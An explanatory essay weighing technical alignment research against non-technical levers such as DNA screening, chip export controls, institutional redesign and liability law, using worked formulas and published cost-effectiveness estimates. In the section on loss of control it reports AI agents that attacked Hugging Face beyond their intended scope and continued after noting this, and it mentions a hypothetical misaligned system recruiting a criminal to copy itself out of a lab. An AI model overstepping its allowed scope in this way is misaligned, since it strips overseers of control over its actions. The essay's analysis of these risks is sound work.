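# When non-technical measures reduce the risk of AI catastrophe more than technical alignment work

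## The question, the levers and the routes to catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event that could not have happened without AI and that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control. Much of the effort to prevent one goes into technical alignment, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend and to check that they do. Other measures lower the risk without changing the goals a system learns in training. A government can restrict the sale of advanced chips, change who decides whether a new model goes on the market, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or require companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

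These measures compete with alignment research for money, skilled people and political attention. A foundation with $10 million can hire alignment researchers or pay for pathogen detection, and a minister with time for one difficult bill has to choose its subject. Both need to know which option offers the largest marginal risk reduction, meaning the fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, from a little more effort on a lever, given what others are already doing.

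This question is different from asking which problem is largest. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt explained the difference in a 2016 talk with an analogy to gold mining. One site has a little gold that is easy to extract, and another has far more in total. The first miner should go to the small site and the next ten to the large one, so which site has priority depends on who is already digging. People take the easy gains first, so in his example the first book on superintelligence mattered a good deal more than the 101st will. In a separate research note, Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. If that is right, each doubling of resources brings about the same gain, and the next dollar has the same return on a problem ten times as large as another if the larger problem already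 receives ten times the spending.

A problem can be large and neglected without being the best one to fund. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on its underlying causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to prevent. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses this example to explain why its formula multiplies scale and neglectedness by solvability. A funder can therefore consistently believe that misaligned AI is the greatest danger of the century and still put the next dollar into air filters, though whether that would be wise depends on the estimates for all three factors.

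### Three routes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advice from over 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It sets mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should keep severe accidents rare, which leaves misuse, misalignment and structural risks as the three routes to catastrophe.

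Misuse is the route in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. For example, a small group that wants to start a pandemic but lacks the training could get hold of a capable model, extract the help it needs, order genetic material, grow a pathogen and release it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

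The second route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them. AI systems have already acted against human intentions on a small scale. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluator METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents noted in their records that the attack was outside the intended scope, but they continued. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same. The incident was far short of catastrophe, and loss of control would also require a system that people cannot switch off or contain afterwards.

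Structural risk arises from competition, concentrated power or gradual dependence, rather than from a single attacker or faulty system. Shah and colleagues define it as harm that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. For example, banks, ministries and armies might hand one decision after another to AI because rivals who keep humans in charge are slower and lose ground. Every system might do what its owner asks, yet after some years no one could take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of outcome passive loss of control, and it counts as structural risk because no system rebels.

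A real catastrophe may involve more than one route. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of a laboratory. A race between companies also makes the other two routes more likely.

### Five levers

Technical alignment is needed because developers do not write a modern model's goals by hand. Training shapes those goals from examples and feedback, and they can differ from what the developers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Alignment researchers try to give better feedback, find the situations where training fails to carry over, and read a model's internal workings. Shah and colleagues add a second line of defence, often called AI control, in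 which developers treat the model as an untrusted insider, restrict its access and monitor its actions. Control does not change a system's goals, but it counts as technical work here because alignment as defined above includes checking.

Biosecurity hardening makes biological attacks harder to mount or less deadly. In DNA order screening, the manufacturer compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and verifies the customer. In a brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls this step a chokepoint because it is where a design on a computer becomes physical material. Screening fails when the database lacks the sequence or the attacker finds a company that does not screen, and the law did not require companies to screen at the time of the brief. If an attack gets past screening, early detection, masks, clean indoor air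 and stockpiled vaccines can limit the harm. All of these measures work regardless of which AI model the attacker used, or whether they used one at all.

Compute supply chain controls limit who may obtain the chips needed to train and run advanced AI, or the machines that make those chips. They affect which actors can build a dangerous system and how soon, but they don't make the system itself any safer. A customer who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them from a cloud company. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), researchers have yet to examine in depth whether governance at the cloud level is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

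Institutional redesign means changing the rules, powers and incentives of the companies, governments and international bodies that make decisions about AI. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risks as their models improve. Most such efforts remain voluntary. A redesign might make the frameworks binding, let a regulator stop a release, or commit rival states to one standard. Shah and colleagues call their technical programme "only half of the picture" and want common standards so that competition does not weaken safety.

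Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it, and insurers can then price the risk in advance. Developers today bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create, as Bengio and colleagues note, so they have a reason to spend too little on prevention. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test longer, and its insurer has a reason to check that it did, so the law does not need to prescribe specific safety methods.

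The table shows which step of each route each lever acts on. Model safeguards have a separate row. These are the filters, refusals and access limits that stop users from getting dangerous help. The entries are based on how the levers work, since no study has measured all the levers on one scale.

| Lever | Misuse | Loss of control | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Little direct effect; may make AI a more reliable tool for an attacker | What the system aims at; whether developers notice that it aims at something else | Indirect: gives regulators behaviour they can demand |
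| Model safeguards | Getting dangerous help from a model | Slight | Slight |
| Biosecurity hardening | Making the pathogen; its spread after release | Only where a system would use a pathogen as its weapon | None |
| Compute supply chain controls | Which groups can train or run a capable model | How soon, and in how many places, dangerous systems exist | Pace of the race; may concentrate power in those who keep the chips |
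| Institutional redesign | Duties to screen orders and customers | Decisions to release a system and to grant it access and permissions | Incentives to race; who holds power; what stays in human hands |
| Liability law | Care taken by developers and DNA suppliers | Care taken before release | Cost of haste; weak where no one is clearly at fault |

The entry for alignment in the first row may be negative. To seize power or build a weapon with AI, a person needs a system that reliably does what it is told, and alignment provides that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) review current alignment techniques in *Misalignment or misuse?* and conclude that many of them plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this, and they look to robustness, AI control and especially good governance to lower the misuse risk that remains.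 They argue for the direction of the effect but do not estimate its size. Even so, an estimate of alignment's net benefit has to subtract any risk it adds on the first route from the risk it removes on the second.

### Which side a measure belongs on

The line between technical and non-technical measures is less clear than it looks in the table. Chip controls and liability law both deal directly with AI, and designing a good chip control takes engineers, but neither is technical alignment. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens uses machine learning but doesn't change the underlying model's goals.

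The Frontier Model Forum avoids the two-way split by classifying safeguards by where they operate. Model-level safeguards change the model itself, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data or teaching the model to refuse. System-level safeguards surround the model without changing its parameters, such as classifiers that scan questions and answers, or rules that limit access to verified researchers. Societal-level safeguards, such as DNA screening and export controls on pathogens, operate outside the model and its deployment. Refusal training is hard to classify. The Forum files it under "behavioral alignment", and developers use the same methods for it as for alignment generally, but its purpose is to guard against users. It changes surface behaviour while leaving the dangerous knowledge in the model, and anyone who can retrain the model can undo it.

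Classifying model safeguards as technical or non-technical can change which category appears to reduce risk more, even if the effect of each measure stays the same. In an invented example, an extra $10 million cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points if spent on alignment research, 0.08 if spent on model safeguards, and 0.04 if spent on societal measures. If safeguards count as technical, the average reduction is 0.05 points for technical measures and 0.04 for non-technical ones. If they count as non-technical, the technical figure falls to 0.02 and the non-technical average rises to 0.06.

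Published definitions of alignment differ in how much they cover. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) distinguishes forward alignment, which works through training and design, from backward alignment, which includes monitoring and even governance controls. If backward alignment counts, part of institutional redesign is alignment work. Großmann describes an even looser usage, in which any harmful outcome is called misalignment after the fact. The word then covers every failure, and every lever counts as alignment. The comparison also depends on how broad each option is. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health. Comparing DNA screening with all of alignment research gives screening the same advantage, so it would be fairer to compare it with the best single alignment project.

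Whether a reduction in risk is credited to technical or non-technical measures can depend on who is deciding. If a liability rule leads a company to hire fifty alignment researchers, their work reduces the risk, but the rule caused the hiring. A legislator deciding on the rule would credit the whole reduction to liability law, while a foundation that might have hired the same fifty people would credit it to alignment research.

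### Resilience as a further layer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups several non-technical levers under societal resilience, the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Against AI-enabled biological attacks, for instance, DNA screening helps societies resist, early detection and quarantine help them absorb the shock, stockpiled medicines speed recovery, and stronger international rules are a form of adaptation. The report presents resilience as a complement to technical safeguards and developers' own risk management. Resilience adds a further layer to defence in depth, the use of independent safeguards so that if one fails, others can hold.

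The case for such a layer is fairly strong. The Frontier Model Forum observes that as models become cheaper, other developers can match today's capabilities and leave out the safeguards, and then only defences outside the model still work. Großmann goes further, arguing that waiting for a solution to alignment, which may never come, delays measures societies already need.

The evidence that the layer works is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI-related harm, and the report's examples come from precedents that did not involve AI. Defensive research can also help attackers. For example, a tool that helps owners find and repair software flaws can help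 thieves find the same flaws. Funding is also limited. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. Low spending suggests that easy gains may remain but does not prove it, for the reason given in the ageing example.

### Points, proportions and disagreement

A claim that some measure "halves the risk" is hard to use without knowing which risk and how large it was. Halving a 1% risk removes half a percentage point, while cutting a 20% risk by a tenth removes two percentage points.

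The two ways of counting can rank the same results differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts for the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, first with business as usual and then with pragmatic mitigations. The average fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17% to 9% for misalignment. The fall is larger for weapons and cyberattacks in percentage points (nine against eight), but larger for misalignment as a share of the original risk (roughly 47% against 43%). A one-point gap is well within the uncertainty of such estimates, so neither ranking deserves much weight. The survey also set a far lower threshold than the definition of AI catastrophe above, counting over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, and the experts had to imagine the mitigations.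 The falls for separate risks can't simply be added up, because the outcomes are probably correlated and the survey did not ask for a joint probability.

The value of each lever also depends on where the danger lies, which is a deeper problem than the choice of units. Biosecurity hardening could address much of the danger if most of it comes from misuse, but if most comes from loss of control, hardening helps only in cases where an AI system would use a pathogen. Which of these is true depends on how AI develops, and Bengio and colleagues consider everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030. This is deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Decision rules for such cases do not require a single agreed forecast, but they still need some estimate of what each lever would achieve if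 a given view of the danger were correct.

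## Models of how much risk each lever removes

A foundation that has to choose between alignment research and biosecurity hardening can set out the comparison with five quantities. Let M be the probability of catastrophe through misuse and L the probability through loss of control, both in percentage points. If the foundation spends its money on alignment, it cuts L by a share a. If it spends the same sum on biosecurity, it cuts M by a share b. It also cuts L by a share c, because a hostile AI system that might have used a pathogen loses one weapon. Alignment therefore removes aL points of risk, and biosecurity removes bM + cL. Biosecurity is the better choice when

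M/L > (a − c)/b

The left side depends on where the risk comes from, and the right side depends on how well each kind of work succeeds. Two people who agree about every experiment in both fields can still choose different kinds of work if they disagree about M and L.

As an invented example, suppose that spending the money on alignment would cut loss-of-control risk by 5% (a), while spending it on biosecurity would cut misuse risk by 20% (b) and loss-of-control risk by 1% (c). The threshold is then (5 − 1)/20, or 0.2, so biosecurity removes more risk whenever misuse is more than a fifth as likely as loss of control. If M is 2 points and L is 6, biosecurity removes 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 points, compared with 0.30 for alignment, even though loss of control is three times as likely as misuse. If M is 0.5 and L is 8, biosecurity removes only 0.18 points, compared with 0.40 for alignment.

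The value of b is easy to overstate because it refers to all misuse, and biosecurity does nothing about other kinds, such as cyberattacks. If biological attacks make up half of M, hardening has to cut them by 40% for b to reach 20%. If it cuts them by only 20%, b is 10% and the threshold doubles to 0.4. Alignment then comes out ahead in the first case, by 0.30 points to 0.26.

The estimate for alignment work may also need correcting, because Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that such work also helps attackers. If it raises M by a share d, the threshold becomes (a − c)/(b + d). A d of 5%, also an invented figure, would lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.16.

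The other levers can be valued the same way. Each one removes some share of the risk on each route, and its value is the total risk it removes across all routes. For example, an institutional reform might leave M unchanged, cut L by 1% and cut structural risk by 10%. If L is 6 points and structural risk is 1 point, the reform would remove 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.16 points.

### Levers that change each other's value

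So far the levers are rivals for the same money, but some of them are worth more together. Chip controls work partly by delaying dangerous systems, and a delay is only as useful as what people do with the time. Suppose safety work removes a share r of L each month. A delay of t months is then worth about

r × t × L

points. If r is 2% and L is 6, a three-month delay is worth about 0.36 points (0.35 if each month's work removes 2% of what is left). If the safety work yields nothing, the delay is worth nothing on this route.

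Chip controls and alignment research are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. If extra funding for alignment raises r from 2% to 3%, the same three months are worth 0.54 points. So a government that values chip controls for the extra time they provide also has a reason to fund alignment research, and paying for the controls by cutting that research makes the controls less valuable.

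The formula can overstate the benefit of delay because it assumes that the extra research happens before the dangerous system exists and that the delay applies to everyone who might build one. If half of L comes from developers whom the controls don't reach, the three months remove 0.18 points of risk instead of 0.36. Safety researchers also need chips, so a shortage could lower r. But the formula omits benefits of delay that don't depend on alignment research. If a country uses the time to stockpile masks and improve pathogen detection, and this removes 1% of M a month, three months add 0.06 points to the benefit when M is 2.

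Other levers are substitutes, so more of one makes the other less valuable. Model safeguards and DNA screening, for example, both hinder the same attacker. If better safeguards halve M from 2 points to 1, a biosecurity programme that cuts misuse by 20% removes 0.2 points of misuse risk instead of 0.4. Adding the 0.06 points from L gives 0.26, which is less than the 0.30 from alignment. The ranking changes even though each programme still cuts the same share of the risk it targets.

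### Money already spent, and defences that fail together

The shares a and b also depend on how much others are spending. Suppose that Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule holds, that doubling spending in either field would cut the risk on the relevant route by 10%, and that alignment already receives $400 million and biosecurity $100 million (all invented figures). Another $10 million would increase the alignment budget by 2.5% and cut L by about 0.36%, or increase the biosecurity budget by 10% and cut M by about 1.4%. If c is small enough to ignore, the threshold is 0.26, compared with 1 if both fields had started with the same budget.

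Neglectedness makes that difference only because the example assumes that doubling spending achieves as much in both fields. If doubling biosecurity spending cut M by 2.5%, the advantage would disappear.

Several defences against the same event are also harder to model, because their failures can share a cause. Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If half of each layer's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as an attacker skilled enough to get past any filter and any screening database, both fail about 5.3% of the time.

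Shared causes of failure also change how much an improvement reduces risk. Halving the second layer's failure rate, from 10% to 5%, halves the joint risk if the layers are independent. If the improvement removes only the failures that the layers do not share, the joint risk falls from 5.3% to 5%. A funder should therefore prefer a mediocre defence to a good one if only the good one fails for the same reasons as the defences already in place. This favours masks and clean air over a second content filter, as long as an attacker cannot defeat them in the same way as the first filter.

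### The size of the whole budget

Economists have mostly modelled how much to spend on AI risk in total, before anyone divides it among levers. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) takes up this question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In his model a typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk of extinction. The person chooses x to maximise

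u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the share of income s that goes to reducing risk satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so v is about 180. With η at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 1.8%, which means spending almost 2% of GDP.

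The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. The constant α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α through a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on it. In his central case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years, φ and ξ are both one half, and the value of future generations is zero. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The table shows the effect of changing one input.

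| Change from Jones's central case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |

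Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, with the starting risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little. In a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026) for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jones put the minimum at 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

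The value of life and the discount rate come from ordinary economic practice. Jones assumes the two inputs that matter most for choosing a lever, φ and ξ, rather than deriving them from the record of any actual programme. He mentions both a virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligence that humans cannot control, but his model has a single risk and a single kind of spending, so it cannot be used to choose between alignment, air filters and export controls.

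The size of the best budget doesn't show which lever works best either. Between the last two rows of the table, spending becomes four times as effective and the best budget rises from 7.2% to 12.5%. But in the central case, where effectiveness is between those two, the best budget is 15.8%. When spending works very well, society gets most of the benefit early and can stop sooner, so a very good lever may need less money than a mediocre one.

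Jones's model can be split by hand to compare loss of control with misuse. Jones shows that spending anything is worthwhile only if ξ × T × W is greater than 1, where T is the number of years before the danger arrives and W is what people would pay to remove the whole removable risk, in years of GDP. In the central case this product is about 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Suppose, as an invented split, that loss of control accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the 1% risk and misuse for 0.2, and that each has its own programme with the same φ and ξ. The product is then 2.4 for loss of control and 0.6 for misuse, so misuse would get no funding.

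That conclusion depends on the assumption that a smaller problem is just as expensive to solve. If spending a year's GDP would remove 90% of the removable misuse risk, the figure for misuse rises above 1. DNA screening costs a tiny fraction of GDP and reaches its limit quickly, so in this model it would have a ξ close to 1 and perhaps a low φ. Both values would have to come from evidence about screening.

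Jones's policy ideas, none of which appears in the equations, are mostly about incentives and institutions. He suggests taxing the chips that run AI to fund safety research, and in the interview with Gilson he sketches international controls like those on nuclear weapons. The chip tax is an example of non-technical and technical work as complements, since the tax would pay for the research.

### Projects that fail or backfire

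The shares a, b and c are averages over a project's possible outcomes, including having no effect or making matters worse. A 2023 report by Laura Duffy for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares charitable causes, accounts for such outcomes in twelve hypothetical projects that each spend $100 million on reducing existential risk. It measures their effects over the next 120 to 180 years in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

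Each project has a probability p of having any effect and a probability g that the effect, if there is one, is good. If it succeeds, it removes R basis points per $1 billion. If it backfires, it adds a fraction k of that amount. The expected reduction is therefore roughly

p × R × [g − (1 − g)k]

The table shows five of the twelve.

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion if it succeeds | Expected basis points per $1 billion |
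|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 |

Duffy considers the first nine scenarios at least possible and the last three implausible. A project that removes about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion does roughly ten times as much good per dollar as distributing malaria nets, even if the donor cares only about the next few generations.

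Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but scenario 7 is a reliable project with a moderate effect, while scenario 9 usually does nothing. When scenario 9 does have an effect, there is a 45% chance that it raises the risk. A funder who looks only at expected value has little reason to prefer either. Duffy also calculated the value for funders who give extra weight to the chance of increasing the risk. At the stronger of the two weightings, scenario 7 kept most of its value and scenario 9 became worse than doing nothing.

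The report does not link any scenario to a specific lever, so reading scenario 7 as a stockpile of masks, or scenario 9 as a political campaign or an ambitious alignment agenda, is the reader's interpretation. The report describes many of its parameters as guesses or considered judgment. It also assumes that every project is beneficial on average, that a project that backfires does no more harm than its success would have done good, and that returns don't diminish as spending grows.

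The scenarios are part of a wider effort by Rethink Priorities to compare causes using its 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. A user enters a range for each input, such as the yearly risk of extinction or the chance that a project backfires. The software then draws 150,000 random combinations and calculates the result of each. This was far too few for existential risk. When the model allowed for a long future, the average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only after billions of draws, because almost all the value came from rare combinations of extreme inputs.

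Under the model's default settings, AI projects have a non-trivial chance of backfiring. The model also draws each input independently, so it ignores correlations between inputs, just as treating two layers of defence as independent ignores correlations between their failures. If the projects most likely to backfire also have the most at stake, for example, the true average effect could be strongly negative while the model shows a gain.

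The tool offers templates for two AI misalignment projects, one small and one very large. A reader asked why the large project was more likely to fail than the small one, and staff agreed that this looked wrong. Rethink Priorities asked users to take all the default assumptions lightly, because the team had concentrated on building a general tool. The tool leaves out projects to improve institutional decision-making, so users cannot compare alignment with institutional redesign.

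### Biosecurity and AI safety in one model

A newer model from the same think tank comes closest to the comparison at the start of this section. It guides a fund that Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May 2026 to divide donations among causes. Possible recipients include Sentinel Bio, which pays for biosecurity work, and two Longview Philanthropy funds, one for frontier AI safety and one for nuclear weapons policy. The sums are still small, with a little over $700,000 distributed in the first round (Webster, *Cross-Cause Fund*).

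For each recipient, staff estimate the benefits in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. The score for one type of benefit is

moral weight × sum over periods of (benefit × discount factor)

and a fund's total is the sum over its types of benefit. A worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* takes a donor who cares only about humans, counts benefits more than 500 years away at a tenth of their value, and judges a fund by its average outcome. Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10³¹, the nuclear fund 1.11 × 10³¹ and the AI fund 1.10 × 10³⁰.

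The numbers are so large because they include everyone who might live if humanity survives. The relevant figure is the ratio, with biosecurity scoring about ten times as high as AI safety. The donor's first $10 million goes to Sentinel Bio.

The model also includes diminishing returns. The donor allocates the money in steps, each time giving to the fund with the highest marginal value, which is recalculated after every step. With $100 million to spend, the donor gives the first $10 million to Sentinel Bio, the second to the nuclear fund, and then mostly alternates between them. Sentinel Bio ends up with $60 million, the nuclear fund with $40 million and the AI fund with nothing.

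This probably doesn't mean that biosecurity is more effective than alignment, or at least not yet. The AI fund supports AI safety broadly, and the launch announcement lists AI policy grants and lobbying for AI regulation as examples of work the model compares, so the fund's score covers more than technical research. Sentinel Bio reduces biological risks that are unrelated to AI, which the definition of AI catastrophe used here excludes.

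The result also depends on a guess about how total extinction risk is split among AI, biological and nuclear causes. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says this split is uncertain and that small changes in it can shift significant portions of the allocation. The unknown ratio M/L poses much the same problem. How much a given project can reduce each risk is also uncertain, so neither side of the inequality is known.

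Users can discount the scores of all the other funds to reflect the chance that an AI catastrophe cancels their benefits. The worked example sets this discount to zero. Sentinel Bio starts about ten times ahead of the AI fund, so the discount would have to exceed 90% before the AI fund won the first grant. The case for ranking the AI fund higher therefore has to be that its work removes more risk than the model assumes, or that AI accounts for more of the total risk.

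A second version of the example changes only the treatment of very good outcomes. It counts outcomes in full up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces their weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. All three scores are now negative. Sentinel Bio falls to −5.18 × 10²⁹ and the AI fund to −2.71 × 10³¹, about fifty times worse. The donor therefore gives everything to global health.

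This shows how heavily the case for any of these funds depends on a few extreme simulations, but it is not evidence of harm.

The adjustment trims only the best outcomes and leaves the harmful ones at full weight, so the change of sign comes partly from the method itself. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the cut-off is a judgment call.

Other features are harder to assess from outside. The *Methodology* describes probability distributions for all inputs, whereas Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* describes most inputs as single best guesses. The model does not capture how grants affect one another. Staff think these effects matter most for AI, where one clumsy policy campaign can damage the prospects of the others. Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, which runs two of the scored funds, but says it does its analyses independently.

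### The price of a basis point

A price per basis point would put very different projects on one scale if everyone meant the same thing by it. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, written some years before he published it, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026) reviews such figures and finds that people often confuse what a reduction in risk is worth with what it costs. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he would be foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. Jones's model is about what a reduction in risk is worth, but a funder choosing between levers needs to know what it costs.

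The figures in the review vary widely, partly for this reason. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, once valued removing a basis point of risk at $20 billion, while one forum user estimated $100 million to $1 billion on gut feeling. Sempere adds a lower and an upper limit. If funders have $3 billion to $15 billion and face a total risk of 7% to 30%, they could afford to pay an average of about $5.4 million per basis point to remove all of it, so anything cheaper is an excellent buy. A project employing 10 to 100 million people for decades to remove a 100% risk would cost around $3 billion per basis point, so anything more expensive is a bad sign.

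His third threshold is the cost of reducing existential risk through technical AI safety research. He assumes that the AI safety community has 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years, and that together they have so far reduced the risk by between 0.01% and 2%. Dividing the total cost by the risk removed gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million.

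The average cost depends on which way the ratio is taken. Averaging dollars per basis point of risk removed gives about $94 billion, because in some simulations the community achieved almost nothing. Averaging basis points per dollar gives the equivalent of about $7 million per basis point. The second average is the relevant one, because a funder has a fixed budget and wants to know how much risk it will remove.

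The most important input is Sempere's subjective estimate of how much risk the community has removed. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspects that the true figure could be higher. Sempere also counts only the community's benefits, although he thinks it may have done harm by drawing attention to powerful AI and helping to found the companies that now build it. The price is also an average over past work. If returns diminish, the next researcher will remove less risk than the average one did, unless a selective training programme such as MATS finds unusually good people, as Sempere believes it does.

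Sempere reports that, under the default settings of the 2023 Rethink Priorities model, spending $8 billion to $20 billion removes 0.6% of existential risk, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

The Effective Institutions Project, a working group that studies how powerful organisations make decisions, has estimated how much risk institutional redesign could remove. Around the start of 2022 it profiled 41 institutions, including OpenAI, DeepMind, the US National Security Council and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. It then built a model with more than 1,700 variables to estimate what $100 million of well-designed effort could achieve at each, allowing for improvements that would have happened anyway. Starting from an 8% risk of existential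 catastrophe over the next century, it concluded that such efforts could reduce the risk by up to 1.2 percentage points. The top ten institutions accounted for more than 70% of this reduction.

Those ten would cost $1 billion and remove about 84 basis points. The other 31 would cost $3.1 billion and remove fewer than 36, or about 12 per $1 billion. If the estimates are roughly right, returns diminish quickly after the most important institutions.

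One reader was unsure whether the headline figure meant about 100 basis points per $1 billion, or only about one basis point if the spending had to continue every year for a century. The project replied that it meant a single $100 million commitment to each institution, so the higher figure was correct if its estimates were of the right order of magnitude.

The project describes its results as something like an upper bound, and they leave out the risk that a campaign does accidental harm. It spent 250 to 300 hours on the whole analysis and put more effort into the relative rankings than the absolute numbers. It chose institutions largely for their power, so it could easily have missed weaker ones that are much easier to change.

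The table converts the main figures to one unit.

| Estimate | What the money pays for | Basis points removed per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, scenarios 1 to 9 | Hypothetical projects of no particular kind | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| Sempere | Technical AI safety research, past average | 37 (median), 136 (mean) |
| Effective Institutions Project, top ten | Better decisions at the most important institutions | About 84, upper bound |
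| Effective Institutions Project, other 31 | Better decisions elsewhere | Under 12, upper bound |

The upper bound for institutional work is better than Sempere's median for technical research but worse than his mean. Neither comparison is fair, since the two estimates start from different totals for existential risk and rest on different people's guesses. None of these models includes an estimate for chip controls or liability law.

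The result of the threshold formula depends heavily on which row is used. With *L* at 6 points, a 5% cut is 30 basis points, which costs about $220 million at Sempere's mean. If alignment projects perform like scenario 7, the same money removes fewer than two basis points, and *a* falls from 5% to about 0.3%. With *b* and *c* left at 20% and 1%, biosecurity then reduces total risk more than alignment does, however small misuse risk is, because it removes more loss-of-control risk.

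## Choosing between levers when probabilities cannot be agreed

Replacing one estimate of what alignment research achieves with another was enough to put biosecurity ahead in the threshold formula. More careful arithmetic won't settle such a case, because the decision-makers disagree about the inputs.

In a small invented example, a funder can spend a fixed sum on alignment research, on biosecurity hardening, or on a split between them. There are three possible states of the world: alignment is tractable, so money spent on it removes a lot of risk; alignment is hard; or most of the danger comes from misuse. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each option removes in each state.

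| Option | Alignment tractable | Alignment hard | Misuse dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on alignment | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All on hardening | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Split | 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The split does slightly better than the average of the other two rows because returns diminish.

Expected value weights each figure by the probability of its state. Someone who is optimistic about alignment might give the three states probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The expected value of alignment is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.94 points, against 1.70 for the split and 1.00 for hardening. A colleague who assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 gets 1.13 for alignment, 1.40 for hardening and 1.48 for the split. The first person would therefore recommend alignment and the second the split, even though they agree on every number in the table.

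If the hard-alignment and misuse states are equally likely, alignment is the best choice when the chance that it is tractable is above about 47%, hardening is best when that chance is below 25%, and the split is best in between. We have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that chance.

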